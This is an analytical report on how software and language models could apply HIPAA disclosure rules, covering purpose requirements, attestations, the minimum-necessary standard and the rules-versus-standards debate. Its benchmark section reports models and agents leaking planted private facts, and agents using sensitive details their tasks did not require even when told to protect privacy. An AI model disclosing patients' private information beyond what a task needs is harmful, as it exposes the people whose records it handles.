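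Compliance has two definitions. Under the cognitive definition, the network must actually have planned in this state of simulated ignorance. Under the behaviourist definition, its actions only have to match what such a planner could have done. An auditor can test only for behaviourist compliance, because the network might have chosen the second advertisement for a kickback even if such a planner could also have chosen it.

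The weaker definition can let a network use gender and still pass the audit. Suppose the second advertisement comes in two equally profitable versions, and the network must look up each visitor's record before showing either. It could show one version to women and the other to men, and each choice would pass. Tschantz and colleagues reply that using gender this way can't have been for marketing, since it earned nothing extra, but it could serve another purpose, such as signalling the visitor's gender to someone else. Comparing how the network treats many women and many men would expose the pattern.

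If the decision-maker is a program, its operator can test this directly by running it twice on records that differ only in gender. Nobody can rerun a doctor's decision this way. Testing either decision-maker requires access to the inputs as well as the output, and a filter that receives only one advertisement cannot determine what the network would have shown someone else.

### Suspicion and other beliefs

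Whether a disclosure is lawful can depend on what someone believes, as well as on their purpose. Under §164.512(f)(4), as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a covered entity may alert the police to a patient's death if it "has a suspicion" that the death may have resulted from criminal conduct.

Two hospitals might send the police identical reports of a fatal insulin overdose. Staff at the first suspect a relative, while staff at the second believe the patient misread the dose and send the report out of habit. This provision covers only the first hospital's disclosure, though another, such as a state reporting law, might cover the second. The first disclosure remains lawful even if detectives later establish that the death was an accident, because the provision requires a suspicion of crime rather than an actual crime.

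A language model could read the chart and flag the overdose as suspicious, perhaps before any doctor did. Its estimate counts as the hospital's suspicion only once a doctor agrees with it. The practical solution is for the doctor to record the suspicion and the reasons for it before the report goes out. A program can check that the entry exists, but not that the doctor actually holds the suspicion.

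A neighbouring provision, on crime victims who are too ill to agree to a disclosure, partly avoids the problem. The police officer must state that the information is not intended for use against the victim, and that waiting would seriously harm immediate police work. The hospital must also decide, using professional judgment, that the disclosure is in the victim's best interests. A program can check a letter for the officer's two statements, because the officer meets those conditions by making them, but a person has to make the hospital's decision.

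### Declarations and attestations

The law often handles purpose the same way, by requiring someone to declare it. A declaration can be false, but it gives an auditor something to test. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor with the authority to demand an explanation could check whether it fits the person's actions.

The most ambitious recent attempt was HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (Federal Register, 2024). It followed the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which returned the regulation of abortion to the states. According to the opinion in *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (FindLaw), the rule barred covered entities from disclosing health information to investigate or impose liability on someone for the mere act of seeking, obtaining, providing or facilitating lawful reproductive health care, or to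 identify someone for either purpose.

A state investigator might, for example, ask a hospital for the record of a patient whose pregnancy ended at nine weeks. The rule prohibited the hospital from disclosing the record if the investigator's aim was to punish the patient for a lawful abortion, but not if the investigator was looking into fraudulent billing. The record would be the same in both cases, and the wording of the request could be too.

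The hospital therefore had to obtain a signed attestation. This duty applied when the information was "potentially related" to reproductive health care and the request was for health oversight, court or administrative proceedings, certain law enforcement uses, or certain uses by coroners and medical examiners (Leloudis, 2024, *2024 HIPAA Final Rule*).

Software could have done much of this work. A classifier can find information related to reproduction, and a program can check whether a form describes the information requested, states that the purpose is not prohibited, and includes a signature and the required warning about penalties. The formal requirements were strict enough for a program to apply. According to a summary by the American Medical Association, even an extra statement on the form made it invalid.

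Even if the form was complete, the hospital had to refuse if it knew that the attestation was false, or if a reasonable covered entity in the same position wouldn't have believed it. If the investigator had announced on television a plan to prosecute the hospital's abortion patients, the form would look the same as an honest investigator's, but the hospital could hardly rely on it. If the hospital later discovered a material falsehood in the attestation, it had to stop disclosing.

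It also had to consider whether the care was lawful where and when the patient received it. If someone else had provided the care, it could presume the care was lawful unless it knew otherwise or received substantial evidence to the contrary. Whether the care was lawful depended on another state's law, and often on medical facts that weren't in the request.

On 18 June 2025, a federal court in Texas vacated most of the rule. Carmen Purl, a doctor, brought the case. Her walk-in clinic received ten to twelve requests a year from the state's child protection agency, each for a complete, unredacted record. HIPAA forbids any reading that would "invalidate or limit" state laws on reporting child abuse or investigating public health, and the court held that even a burden or a delay counts as a limit. It also held that HHS had redefined statutory terms unlawfully and claimed powers that Congress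 hadn't clearly given it. The court did not object that purposes are unknowable.

Several of the burdens the court listed correspond to the steps above. One was screening records for reproductive information, which would now take much less work with a classifier. Another was judging whether care was lawful, which a better classifier wouldn't have helped with. The court wrote that doctors "cannot answer legal questions that divide Supreme Court Justices".

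The government didn't appeal, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Appeals Dropped of Decision Vacating HIPAA Reproductive Health Privacy Rule* (2025). Two cities and a doctors' group tried to defend the rule in the government's place but withdrew, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed their appeal on 10 September 2025 (*Purl v. HHS*, 2025). The prohibition and the attestation requirement are therefore no longer in force. Some changes to patients' privacy notices survived, and HHS set a compliance deadline of 16 February 2026 for them.

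In June 2026, eCFR, the online code of regulations, still included the vacated section, *§ 164.509 Uses and disclosures for which an attestation is required*. A compliance program that loaded its rules from that page would have kept withholding records from investigators who didn't supply attestations that the law no longer required.

### Inferring purpose from a conversation

A language model often has access to much more than one outgoing message, so it may be able to infer the purpose of a request. Someone who asks a clinic's chatbot for a patient's result, then for her home address and then for the hours when she is alone is probably not arranging treatment. Psychologists and computer scientists have long studied this kind of inference as plan recognition, in which a program finds the goal that best explains a series of actions. Current models do this well in ordinary language, so a clinic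 has good reason to take the results into account.

The inference is strongest when the conversation contradicts the stated purpose. It is much weaker when used to confirm that purpose, because a person with a forbidden purpose has good reason to state a permitted one. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,500 are for treatment and 500 are improper. If the requester says "for treatment" in 99% of the treatment requests and 90% of the improper ones, about 4.6% of the requests with that statement are improper, compared with 5% of all requests. If the clinic instead looks for an appointment with the requesting doctor, and finds one for 95% of the treatment requests but only 1% of the improper ones, about one in 1,800 requests with an appointment is improper.

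A long conversation is harder to fake than a single phrase, and an appointment is harder still, but neither proves why someone wants a patient's information. The endocrinologist who gives talks for the drug company has a real appointment with Maria Lopez, but could still want her information for the company's use.

He may also want both to treat her and to please the company. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) pointed out in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, an earlier version of their work, that most people pursue several purposes at once, which can make it hard to say which purpose a given action serves. The same difficulty arises in law, and a perfect transcript of his request wouldn't remove it. The purpose helps determine not only whether her record may be released to him but also how much of it he may have.

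An honest purpose can also change. The endocrinologist might request the result in March solely to adjust her insulin, then pass it to the company in May, when it offers him more money. A model that judged his purpose honest in March would have been correct.

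## How much information is the minimum necessary

Someone with an honest purpose may be entitled to only part of a record. Section 164.502(b) of the Privacy Rule, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires a covered entity to make "reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for its purpose. Business associates have the same duty, which applies when an organisation uses information internally, discloses it, or requests it from another covered entity or business associate.

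The safe harbor lists 18 identifiers that a program can look for, but the minimum-necessary requirement has no such list. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* traces it to confidentiality codes already in common use and describes it as flexible enough to suit the circumstances of any covered entity. The requirement calls for "reasonable efforts," so a clinic doesn't have to find the smallest amount of information that would do.

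### Six exceptions

Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* lists the cases in which the requirement doesn't apply:

- disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment;
- disclosures to the patient;
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorized;
- uses and disclosures that a law requires;
- disclosures to HHS for enforcing the Privacy Rule;
- uses and disclosures that HIPAA's other administrative rules require, such as its standards for electronic billing.

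These exceptions cover three of the five disclosures of the Lopez sentence at the start of this report: those to Maria Lopez herself, to her endocrinologist, and to her employer with her authorization. The disclosure to her employer without an authorization is unlawful however little the clinic sends. The minimum necessary limit therefore matters only for the disclosure to her health insurer. A filter that trimmed every outgoing message to a minimum would mostly enforce a limit that HIPAA doesn't set, and it might remove something the endocrinologist needed.

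The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, but not uses. If a nurse at the clinic opens Maria Lopez's record to treat her, the record stays inside the clinic, so this is a use and the minimum necessary requirement applies. The requirement doesn't apply if the nurse sends the same record to the endocrinologist's practice, because that is a disclosure for treatment.

HHS proposed another exception in January 2021, for coordinating the care of individual patients. The existing exception covers providers who treat a patient, but not a health plan's care manager who arranges the patient's services. The proposal was inactive during Joe Biden's presidency and was revived in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) lists an exception for disclosures involving health plans among the changes the final rule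 might contain.

According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, HHS published that rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027. Until then, the six exceptions above still apply. If the published text includes the new exception, a care manager at Maria Lopez's insurer will be allowed to receive her record without the minimum necessary limit, but the insurer's claims department will still be allowed to receive only what it needs for payment.

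Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* that the final rule will also let covered entities disclose health information to social services agencies and community organisations for care coordination without the patient's authorization, under §164.506(c)(6), and that organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply. A clinic could then tell a housing agency why Maria Lopez keeps missing appointments. None of the six exceptions covers a disclosure merely because it goes to a housing agency, so unless the new text exempts such disclosures, the clinic will have to decide how much a housing officer needs to know about her diabetes.

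### Roles, protocols and individual review

Where the requirement applies, §164.514(d) (eCFR, July 2026) sets out how to meet it. For internal uses, the clinic must identify which staff need health information for their work, which categories they need and on what conditions, then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. A billing clerk might see visit codes and diagnoses but not therapy records. Once the clinic has made this list, a policy gate can enforce it. Language models wrote similar access lists for Thornton and colleagues' fictional clinic, with uneven results.

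For routine disclosures, the clinic must have policies or standard protocols that limit what it sends. An insurance claim, for example, can always contain the same fields. For all other disclosures, the clinic must develop criteria and review each request against them. The regulation doesn't require a person to do the review, so software could at least prepare it if it receives the request and the purpose as well as the record.

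The clinic doesn't always have to work out the minimum itself. It may treat another covered entity's request as the minimum necessary if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. It may do the same with requests from public officials, and from professionals who work for it, if they state that they are asking for no more than they need. Researchers can instead supply documentation, such as a review board's waiver of patient authorization.

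An insurer is a covered entity, so a clinic can usually send the fields the insurer requests. The insurer must likewise limit its request to the minimum necessary. A program can easily check that an outgoing file contains only the requested fields, but deciding whether it is reasonable to rely on the request is harder. If an insurer asks for ten years of notes before paying for one blood test, the clinic has good reason to question the request.

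Finally, these provisions prohibit using, disclosing or requesting an entire medical record unless someone has specifically justified needing all of it. A classifier that reads an outgoing file can't always tell whether it is an entire record, because three pages could be a new patient's whole record or a short extract from a longer one.

In 2020, the insurer Aetna paid HHS $1 million to settle an investigation into three breaches. HHS found that Aetna had failed to limit disclosures to the minimum necessary, though the settlement also covered other failings. In one breach, in 2017, Aetna mailed benefit notices in window envelopes that showed the words "HIV medication" below the member's name and address. The mailing affected 11,887 people. In another, the envelopes showed the name and logo of a heart study in which the members were taking part.

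The HIV notices were addressed to the members, and disclosures to the patient are exempt from the minimum necessary standard. The excess disclosure was to anyone else who handled or saw the envelope. A classifier that checked the notices before printing would have received the same text whether or not the envelope had a window.

### Choosing fields for a purpose

The requirement can be written as a selection problem. Let F be the set of fields in a record and S the subset that the clinic discloses. Let U_p(S) be the usefulness of S for purpose p, and k_p the level that the task needs. The minimum necessary disclosure is a set S that solves

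minimize |S|, subject to S ⊆ F and U_p(S) ≥ k_p

where |S| is the number of fields in S. Some fields reveal more than others, so a clinic could give each field f a sensitivity weight w(f) and minimize the total weight instead.

A record with ten fields has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and a computer can try them all. A record with 40 fields has over a trillion, so a program can instead start with the full record and go through the fields one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining fields are still enough for the disclosure's purpose. If extra fields never make a disclosure less useful, no more fields can be dropped from the final set. A different set might be smaller, but "reasonable efforts" probably doesn't require the clinic to find it.

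Supplying U_p and k_p is the difficult part, because the record contains neither. Suppose the clinic's record for Maria Lopez has ten fields, and three people need information from it.

| Field | Payment claim | Specialist referral | Employer's fitness-for-work request, with authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Date of birth | Needed | Needed | |
| Insurance number | Needed | | |
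| Home address | | | |
| Visit date and billing code | Needed | | |
| Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | Needed | Needed | |
| HbA1c: 9.2% | | Needed | |
| Medicines | | Needed | |
| Past depression | | Perhaps | |
| Fitness statement: "fit for work with regular meal breaks" | | | Needed |
| Does minimum necessary apply? | Yes | No (treatment) | No (authorized) |

The minimum for the claim is five fields, assuming the insurer identifies members by name, date of birth and insurance number. If the clinic bills in HIPAA's standard electronic format, the sixth exception covers whatever the format requires, which may include her address. The limit then matters mainly for optional fields and attachments, such as a doctor's notes.

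The specialist needs five fields, or six if the patient's depression affects how she manages her diabetes. The minimum-necessary requirement doesn't stop the clinic from sending all ten, because the disclosure is for treatment. A careful clinic might still leave out her insurance number as good practice, but this part of the law doesn't require it.

The employer needs only her name and the fitness statement, but here the signed form sets the legal limit. If the form validly covers her whole record, the clinic may send all of it. A language model can help only if it has the form, by matching the form's wording to the fields in the record.

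### Why a fixed label for each field fails

Whether a field is necessary depends on the purpose, which is one reason a program can't correctly label each field "necessary" or "unnecessary" from its content. Maria Lopez's HbA1c result is necessary for the referral but not for the routine claim.

Naming a broad purpose, such as payment, doesn't settle which information is necessary. Suppose the patient's insurer pays for a newer diabetes drug only if her HbA1c is above 8%, so the clinic has to show that it is. The sender, recipient and patient are the same as for the routine claim, and HIPAA classes both disclosures as payment, but the HbA1c result is necessary only for the drug coverage.

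The other reason is that fields can replace one another. Suppose the insurer will accept either the HbA1c result or a doctor's signed statement that it is above 8%. Call these fields a and b. Then, with the other required fields in place,

U_p({a}) ≥ k_p and U_p({b}) ≥ k_p, but U_p(∅) < k_p

A classifier that tests each field separately can make two mistakes. If it keeps every field that would be enough on its own, it keeps both fields and sends one too many. If it removes every field the insurer could manage without, given the rest of the record, it removes both, and the insurer refuses to pay. It should send only one, preferably the statement, which reveals less. The one-at-a-time shortcut avoids both mistakes because it drops one field and then tests what is left.

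The least revealing answer may not be in the record. If no doctor has written the statement, someone can derive it from the 9.2% figure. The formula allows for this only if F includes facts derived from the record as well as its existing fields. Language models have an advantage here because they can turn a lab report into a single sentence that answers the insurer's question.

### What models disclose when they answer

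MedPriv-Bench tests both whether a model's answers leak planted sensitive facts and how useful the answers are. Guan and colleagues used 738 of its 2,938 questions for the main test. For each question, they had a model write a reference answer that balanced privacy against usefulness. GPT-5-mini then scored other models' answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered the points in the reference answer. An answer counted as a leak if it revealed at least one planted fact.

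The researchers tested nine models, with and without an instruction to protect privacy. They also tried two stronger measures on some of the models: fine-tuning, which meant further training on the benchmark's own training questions, and local differential privacy, which randomly replaced some of the model's next words with other likely ones.

| Model and protection | Usefulness (out of 5) | Answers that leaked |
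|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.89 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano, privacy instruction | 4.88 | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, instruction and 100-word limit | 4.53 | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.71 | 89.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, privacy instruction | 4.60 | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 4.54 | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.6, privacy instruction | 4.48 | 85.6% |
| Med42-v2-8B (a medical model) | 3.87 | 85.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B, fine-tuned | 4.25 | 50.5% |
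| Med42-v2-8B, random replacement | 3.03 | 31.3% |

The instruction helped some models a lot but did not help Qwen 3.6. It worked best on details that could identify someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed 36.1% of those details without the instruction and 6.2% with it. For facts about mental health, its rate fell from 88.3% to only 61.1%. None of the nine models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may follow such an instruction better.

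Comparisons between models are unreliable because the classifier that counted the leaks made different errors on different models. In a sample of 50 answers from each of seven models, it found leaks in 80% of Qwen 3.6's answers and 28% of GPT-5-nano's. Human reviewers found leaks in 41% of each model's answers. GPT-5-nano's answers were the longest, at 652 words on average, and the classifier often missed leaks in them. The benefit of the word limit is still probably real, since short answers should have been easier for the classifier to check.

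Brevity is a less effective stand-in for the minimum-necessary requirement than Guan and colleagues claim. The planted facts help to answer the questions, so some of the "leaks" may be information that the task needs. For example, a nurse planning a patient's discharge on insulin has to know that the patient has no refrigerator. If an answer leaves this out, the usefulness score may not drop, because the reference answer was written with privacy in mind. A short answer can also disclose too much, for example if ten of its 100 words describe an irrelevant episode of depression.

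The benchmark also doesn't record whether one of the six exceptions covers the person asking. The results are stronger evidence that models tend to repeat whatever they are given than that they break this part of HIPAA.

Agents, which act for a user by sending messages or filling in forms, show a similar tendency. Guan and colleagues cite PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark in which models answered privacy questions correctly but still leaked private information when carrying out a user's instructions. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, both now far out of date, leaked in about 26% and 39% of cases respectively, even when instructed to protect privacy.

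AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Meta, comes closer to the selection problem. It gives agents private information and tasks on websites, and allows them to use a sensitive detail only if the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all sometimes used sensitive details that their tasks didn't require.

### Could a model do better than a protocol?

Fixed protocols are crude, and a model given the task could plausibly do better. If a claim concerns the newer drug, the model could add the proof that the insurer requires and leave out everything else. The fine-tuning result gives this some support, since training made Med42-v2-8B more useful and also reduced how much it leaked. But Guan and colleagues didn't compare any model with a fixed list of fields, so their results don't establish which works better.

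An invented example illustrates what such a comparison would depend on. Suppose the clinic sends 1,000 claims, and 40 of them need the HbA1c result. A protocol that never includes the result delays those 40 claims until the insurer asks again, and one that always includes it makes 960 unnecessary disclosures. A model that decides correctly for 95% of each kind of claim delays two claims and makes 48 unnecessary disclosures.

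The model is clearly better than always sending the result. It is better than never sending the result only if an unnecessary disclosure is less than about 0.8 times as bad as a delayed claim (38/48). At 99% accuracy, this threshold rises to about 4. Many clinics would still prefer the delays, because they can send a missing result the next day but can't take back one they shouldn't have sent.

If the insurer's form has a box for drug approvals, the clinic can instead use one protocol for those requests and another for routine claims, without a model. This makes no errors in either direction if every form is filled in correctly. A model is more useful for requests that no protocol anticipates, such as when an insurer writes to dispute one visit and asks for "supporting records". HIPAA requires an individual review of such requests anyway, and a model given both the letter and the record can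 suggest which pages to send.

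## Rules, standards and what software can apply

HHS's minimum-necessary requirement calls for "reasonable efforts", so each clinic has to work out what is reasonable for each request. HHS could instead have listed the permitted fields for each kind of request. Legal theorists would call such a list a rule and the "reasonable efforts" requirement a standard. Their debate about when to use each explains why some privacy duties are easier to program than others.

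### Content before or after the act

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard as one whose content a judge or official sets afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

For a few years in the 1990s, Montana used a standard instead of a numerical daytime speed limit for cars, requiring only a reasonable speed for the conditions. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* also uses this example. In 1998, the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague in the case of a man ticketed for driving at 85 mph. The officer who stopped him couldn't name a speed that would have been lawful. The legislature then set a limit of 75 mph.

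Kaplow's argument is mainly about cost. Rules usually cost more to make, because somebody has to study the problem and settle the details in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, because that work comes up again in every case. Let M be the cost of making a command, c the cost of applying it once, and n the number of cases, with R for the rule and S for the standard. The rule is cheaper overall when M_R + n·c_R < M_S + n·c_S, or

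n > (M_R − M_S) / (c_S − c_R)

Suppose a hospital group pays lawyers and billing staff $60,000 to write a list of fields for payment claims, and checking a claim against the list costs $2. A one-page instruction to send "no more than is reasonable" costs $2,000 to write, but judging each claim takes $31 of an employee's time. The rule costs $58,000 more to write and saves $29 per claim, so it becomes cheaper after 2,000 claims.

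| Disclosures | Cost with the rule | Cost with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60,080 | $3,240 |
| 2,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| 50,000 | $160,000 | $1,552,000 |

The cases also have to be similar. If the 50,000 disclosures were of 500 different types, and each type needed its own $60,000 list, the rules would cost about $30 million. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to have a protocol for insurance claims and leave the occasional letter from a lawyer to somebody's judgment, which is roughly what HIPAA requires.

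People who have to obey the law also have to spend time or money finding out what it requires. A receptionist can check a list in seconds, but may need to call a lawyer to find out what is reasonable, and may not bother. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when it is easier to look up.

If a language model could judge each claim for $3, the hospital would need 58,000 claims before the rule paid for itself. At 50,000 claims, the standard would be slightly cheaper, provided the model judged them well. *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes this argument in general terms: better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain, which removes part of their disadvantage. But models can also help to write rules, and if they cut the cost of the list to $10,000, the break-even point falls back to 8,000 claims.

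### Rules that cover too much or too little

The philosopher Frederick Schauer described a different drawback of rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule targets a feature that usually accompanies the harm its makers want to prevent. A restaurant might ban dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban is overinclusive because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and underinclusive because it admits a customer with a loud radio.

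To keep strangers from learning about patients' health, a clinic might set its filter to hold every outgoing message that contains a patient's name and a lab value. The filter would hold Maria Lopez's referral to her endocrinologist, but release a note to her neighbour saying that "the lady at number 12" has had to give up sugar on doctor's orders. A better detector can catch the note, but it would still hold the referral, because the referral contains both a patient's name and a lab value.

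Schauer didn't conclude that people should set a rule aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose. Someone who does that is applying the purpose, and the rule makes no difference. Some people who depart from a rule will also misjudge the situation, so it may be worth accepting an occasional bad result from following the rule to prevent worse ones.

Whether it is acceptable depends on how many errors there are and how much harm they do. Suppose the hospital's list gives the wrong result for 2% of its 50,000 claims, and employees judging each claim would get 0.5% wrong. The list causes 750 more errors but saves $1,392,000, so it is the better choice unless the average error does more than $1,856 of harm. A misdirected billing code probably does less harm than that, but an HIV result sent to an employer could easily do more.

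Kaplow cautioned that critics often compare a simple rule with a standard that lets a judge consider everything, then blame the rule's form for problems caused by its simplicity. Lawmakers can also write complicated rules, with exceptions for patients, treating doctors and court orders. HIPAA's disclosure provisions, which DeYoung and colleagues translated into 84 clauses, are partly an attempt to do this. Each exception makes the rule fit better, but the rule takes more work to write and usually depends on another fact that somebody has to look up.

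### Missing facts and open-ended terms

A program can fail to apply a provision because it lacks a fact, or because nobody has decided what the provision requires. The first problem is separate from the choice between rules and standards.

| | The text is enough | The program also needs context |
|---|---|---|
| Precise command | A court filing may show only the last four digits of a Social Security number | A clinic may not rely on an authorization after its expiry date |
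| Open-ended command | An authorization form must be in plain language | A clinic must make reasonable efforts to limit what it sends |

The expiry date is exact, but nothing in an outgoing lab report shows whether the patient's authorization form has expired. The plain-language requirement in §164.508(c)(3) is inexact. A program can read every word of the form, but two careful readers may still disagree about whether "redisclosure" is plain English.

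More input solves the problem of missing facts. Once the clinic connects its consent records, the program only has to compare two dates. More input doesn't resolve open-ended terms in the same way. The error floor for a classifier fell to zero when it received the whole context, but only on the assumption that every combination of text and context was definitely lawful or definitely unlawful.

Suppose an insurer disputes one visit and asks for "supporting records", and the clinic considers sending three years of notes. Ten experienced privacy officers review the request with all the relevant facts. Six think three years is too much and four think it is reasonable. A program that predicts the answer of an officer chosen at random can be right at most 60% of the time. More facts about the request won't help, since the officers already had them all. The program could do better if it knew which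 officer would decide, but only by predicting that officer's opinion.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have disagreed with this description, because he held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies existing law. If he was right, either the six officers or the four are mistaken, and a sufficiently good model might identify which. The difficulty of applying an open-ended standard would then come from limited ability, and models are becoming more capable. The clinic would still need someone with the authority to settle the matter, because both groups of officers already believe they are right.

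Many cases under a standard are easy, however. A language model that knows the purpose can reject a request for ten years of notes about one blood test as readily as a privacy officer can. Open terms can also become precise over time. If HHS announced that one year of notes was enough for a disputed visit, it would turn the standard into a rule on that point, and a program would need only the dates and the type of request to apply it.

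### Can prediction turn standards into instructions?

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. In their scheme, lawmakers set a general goal and machines translate it into a very large set of simple commands, called micro-directives. The machines then send each person the command that fits the situation. If the goal is road safety, for instance, a driver might see a speed limit of 48 miles per hour on the dashboard, calculated for the road, the rain and the driver's record.

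A clinic clerk answering the insurer might see the instruction "Send the claim fields and the doctor's statement. Leave out the HbA1c result." This would be as easy to follow as a rule and as closely fitted to the request as a standard. The clerk also would not have to guess what a regulator might later call reasonable.

The scheme doesn't help a classifier that sees only the text, because the system would need to know who was asking and why. The scheme assumes that plenty of facts are available and offers a way to deal with open-ended terms. To do that successfully, it also needs a precise goal and enough evidence about how to reach it.

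A machine can't choose a speed limit from the word "safety" alone. Someone has to specify how much delay is acceptable to prevent one death. Similarly, for a system that decides what to send an insurer, someone has to specify how many delayed claims are as bad as one unnecessary disclosure. HIPAA contains no such ratio. Casey and Niblett recognize that someone must choose, and they leave goals to lawmakers. But lawmakers often write "reasonable" because they couldn't agree on the trade-off or didn't foresee the cases. To get micro-directives, they would have to make the decisions that the standard let them postpone. If they don't, the company that builds the system will probably make those decisions, and few people outside the company will see how.

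There are also few decided cases to learn from. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue for violations, and HHS's published settlements resolve investigations without a court ruling on the facts. If a developer found 12 past decisions about requests like the insurer's, and seven went against the clinic, the rate would be 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 81%. The developer could barely predict the next decision from that. The 12 would also be unrepresentative, since ordinary disclosures rarely reach a regulator.

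This objection was stronger in 2015, when legal prediction mostly meant fitting statistics to past cases. A current language model can read the regulation, the official guidance and the request, and reason to an answer without any decided case on the point. The shortage of cases still makes testing difficult, because a hospital has very little it can use to check whether the model applies "reasonable" as the law requires.

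### How models read written rules

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were largely unaffected by how the defendant was portrayed, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy more than precedent. Prompts encouraging GPT-4o to decide like the judges made little difference.

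University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* presents this as a contrast between formalists, who follow legal rules strictly, and realists, who are open to considerations such as fairness. Posner and Saran later repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the federal judges did so about half the time.

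Posner and Saran concluded from the first experiment that AI should support human judges, not replace them. The results are more encouraging for privacy decisions than that conclusion suggests, because whether a clinic may release someone's test result shouldn't depend on how likeable the patient is. Where a rule is precise, a hospital wants it applied strictly. The experiments are less informative about standards such as "reasonable efforts", where the decision-maker is supposed to weigh circumstances that no precedent lists and there may be no correct result to score against.

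Developers increasingly govern AI models with principles written in ordinary language, which different readers can apply differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two remedies borrowed from law. One rewrote ambiguous principles until readers disagreed less, much as an agency might amend a regulation. The other gave readers instructions for interpreting the text, similar to the canons of construction that courts use to read statutes. On 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, both remedies made a panel of models more consistent in their interpretations.

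A hospital could use the same method to find the vague parts of its own disclosure policy before a filter applies them. But ten interpreters may agree on a reading that a court would reject. Rewriting a rule so that interpreters agree more is also a form of lawmaking. A program that changes "a reasonable period" to "one year" settles a question that the drafters left open, and agreement among models is a poor reason to prefer one year to three.

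### Reasons and a way to object

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, warned of this kind of hidden lawmaking in government benefit systems. When Colorado automated its system, programmers changed more than 900 rules while translating them into code. Nobody had voted on the changes or invited comments on them, and officials couldn't easily see them.

Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home, and this status can entitle them to more food stamps. The system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misreported the stay, or the code may wrongly exclude anyone who has lived with relatives. The system also required caseworkers to record whether a person was a "beggar", a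 question with no basis in federal or state policy, and that answer could have counted against her too. She can't find out which of these went wrong, so she can't prepare an argument.

A patient whose clinic's software blocks access to her own records would be in a similar position. The software might have confused her with another Maria Lopez, read an out-of-date consent record or misapplied the law, and each error calls for a different reply.

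Citron concluded that agencies shouldn't automate decisions best suited to standards, and she treated phrases such as "the decision maker may" as signs that a person should decide. She argued that software inherently applies rules because it fixes the outcome for a set of facts in advance. That no longer holds for language models, which can apply "reasonable" to a situation no programmer anticipated. Their outcomes also aren't fixed in advance, since the same model labelled the same documents differently from run to run in Thornton and colleagues' experiment. This weakens Citron's technical argument against automation but makes her procedural worries more serious, because an inspector can at least find and correct a wrong rule in code.

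Her proposed safeguards are less dated than her account of software. She recommends that systems keep an audit trail recording the facts, who entered them, and the rule behind each step. Hearing officers should learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer despite contrary evidence, and should explain in detail why they relied on the computer. Where people keep their discretion, the software can list the factors to consider and require decision-makers to enter their reasons.

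Citron also found a flaw in how US courts decide what procedures the government owes someone. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost of the extra procedure. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to examine the code behind a decision worth $2,000 to one claimant. A court that considers only that claimant will refuse the examination. But if the expert finds a bug that affects 500 such people, correcting it is worth $1 million. The same reasoning applies to a privacy filter, where one patient's complaint can reveal an error that affects thousands of messages.

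These arguments concern government agencies, and the constitutional guarantee of due process doesn't bind a private clinic. HIPAA supplies a partial substitute. Under §164.524(d), a clinic that refuses patients access to their records must tell them in plain language the basis for the refusal, any right to have it reviewed, and how to complain. A notice saying only that a filter blocked the request would be unlikely to meet that requirement. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo argue more broadly that agencies should adopt such tools only when they strengthen the grounds of the agency's legitimacy, not merely to save money.

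Other critics object to automated judgment even when it is accurate. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi argues that a system could predict every ruling of a good judge and still be unfit to rule, because its predictions come from correlations in legal texts and not from the kind of rationale that a valid decision needs. Models that give fluent reasons with their verdicts don't fully answer this objection, since those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. The objection is weaker against a filter than against a judge, because the law doesn't require a clerk who holds back a fax to write an opinion, as long as someone can justify the decision when it is challenged.

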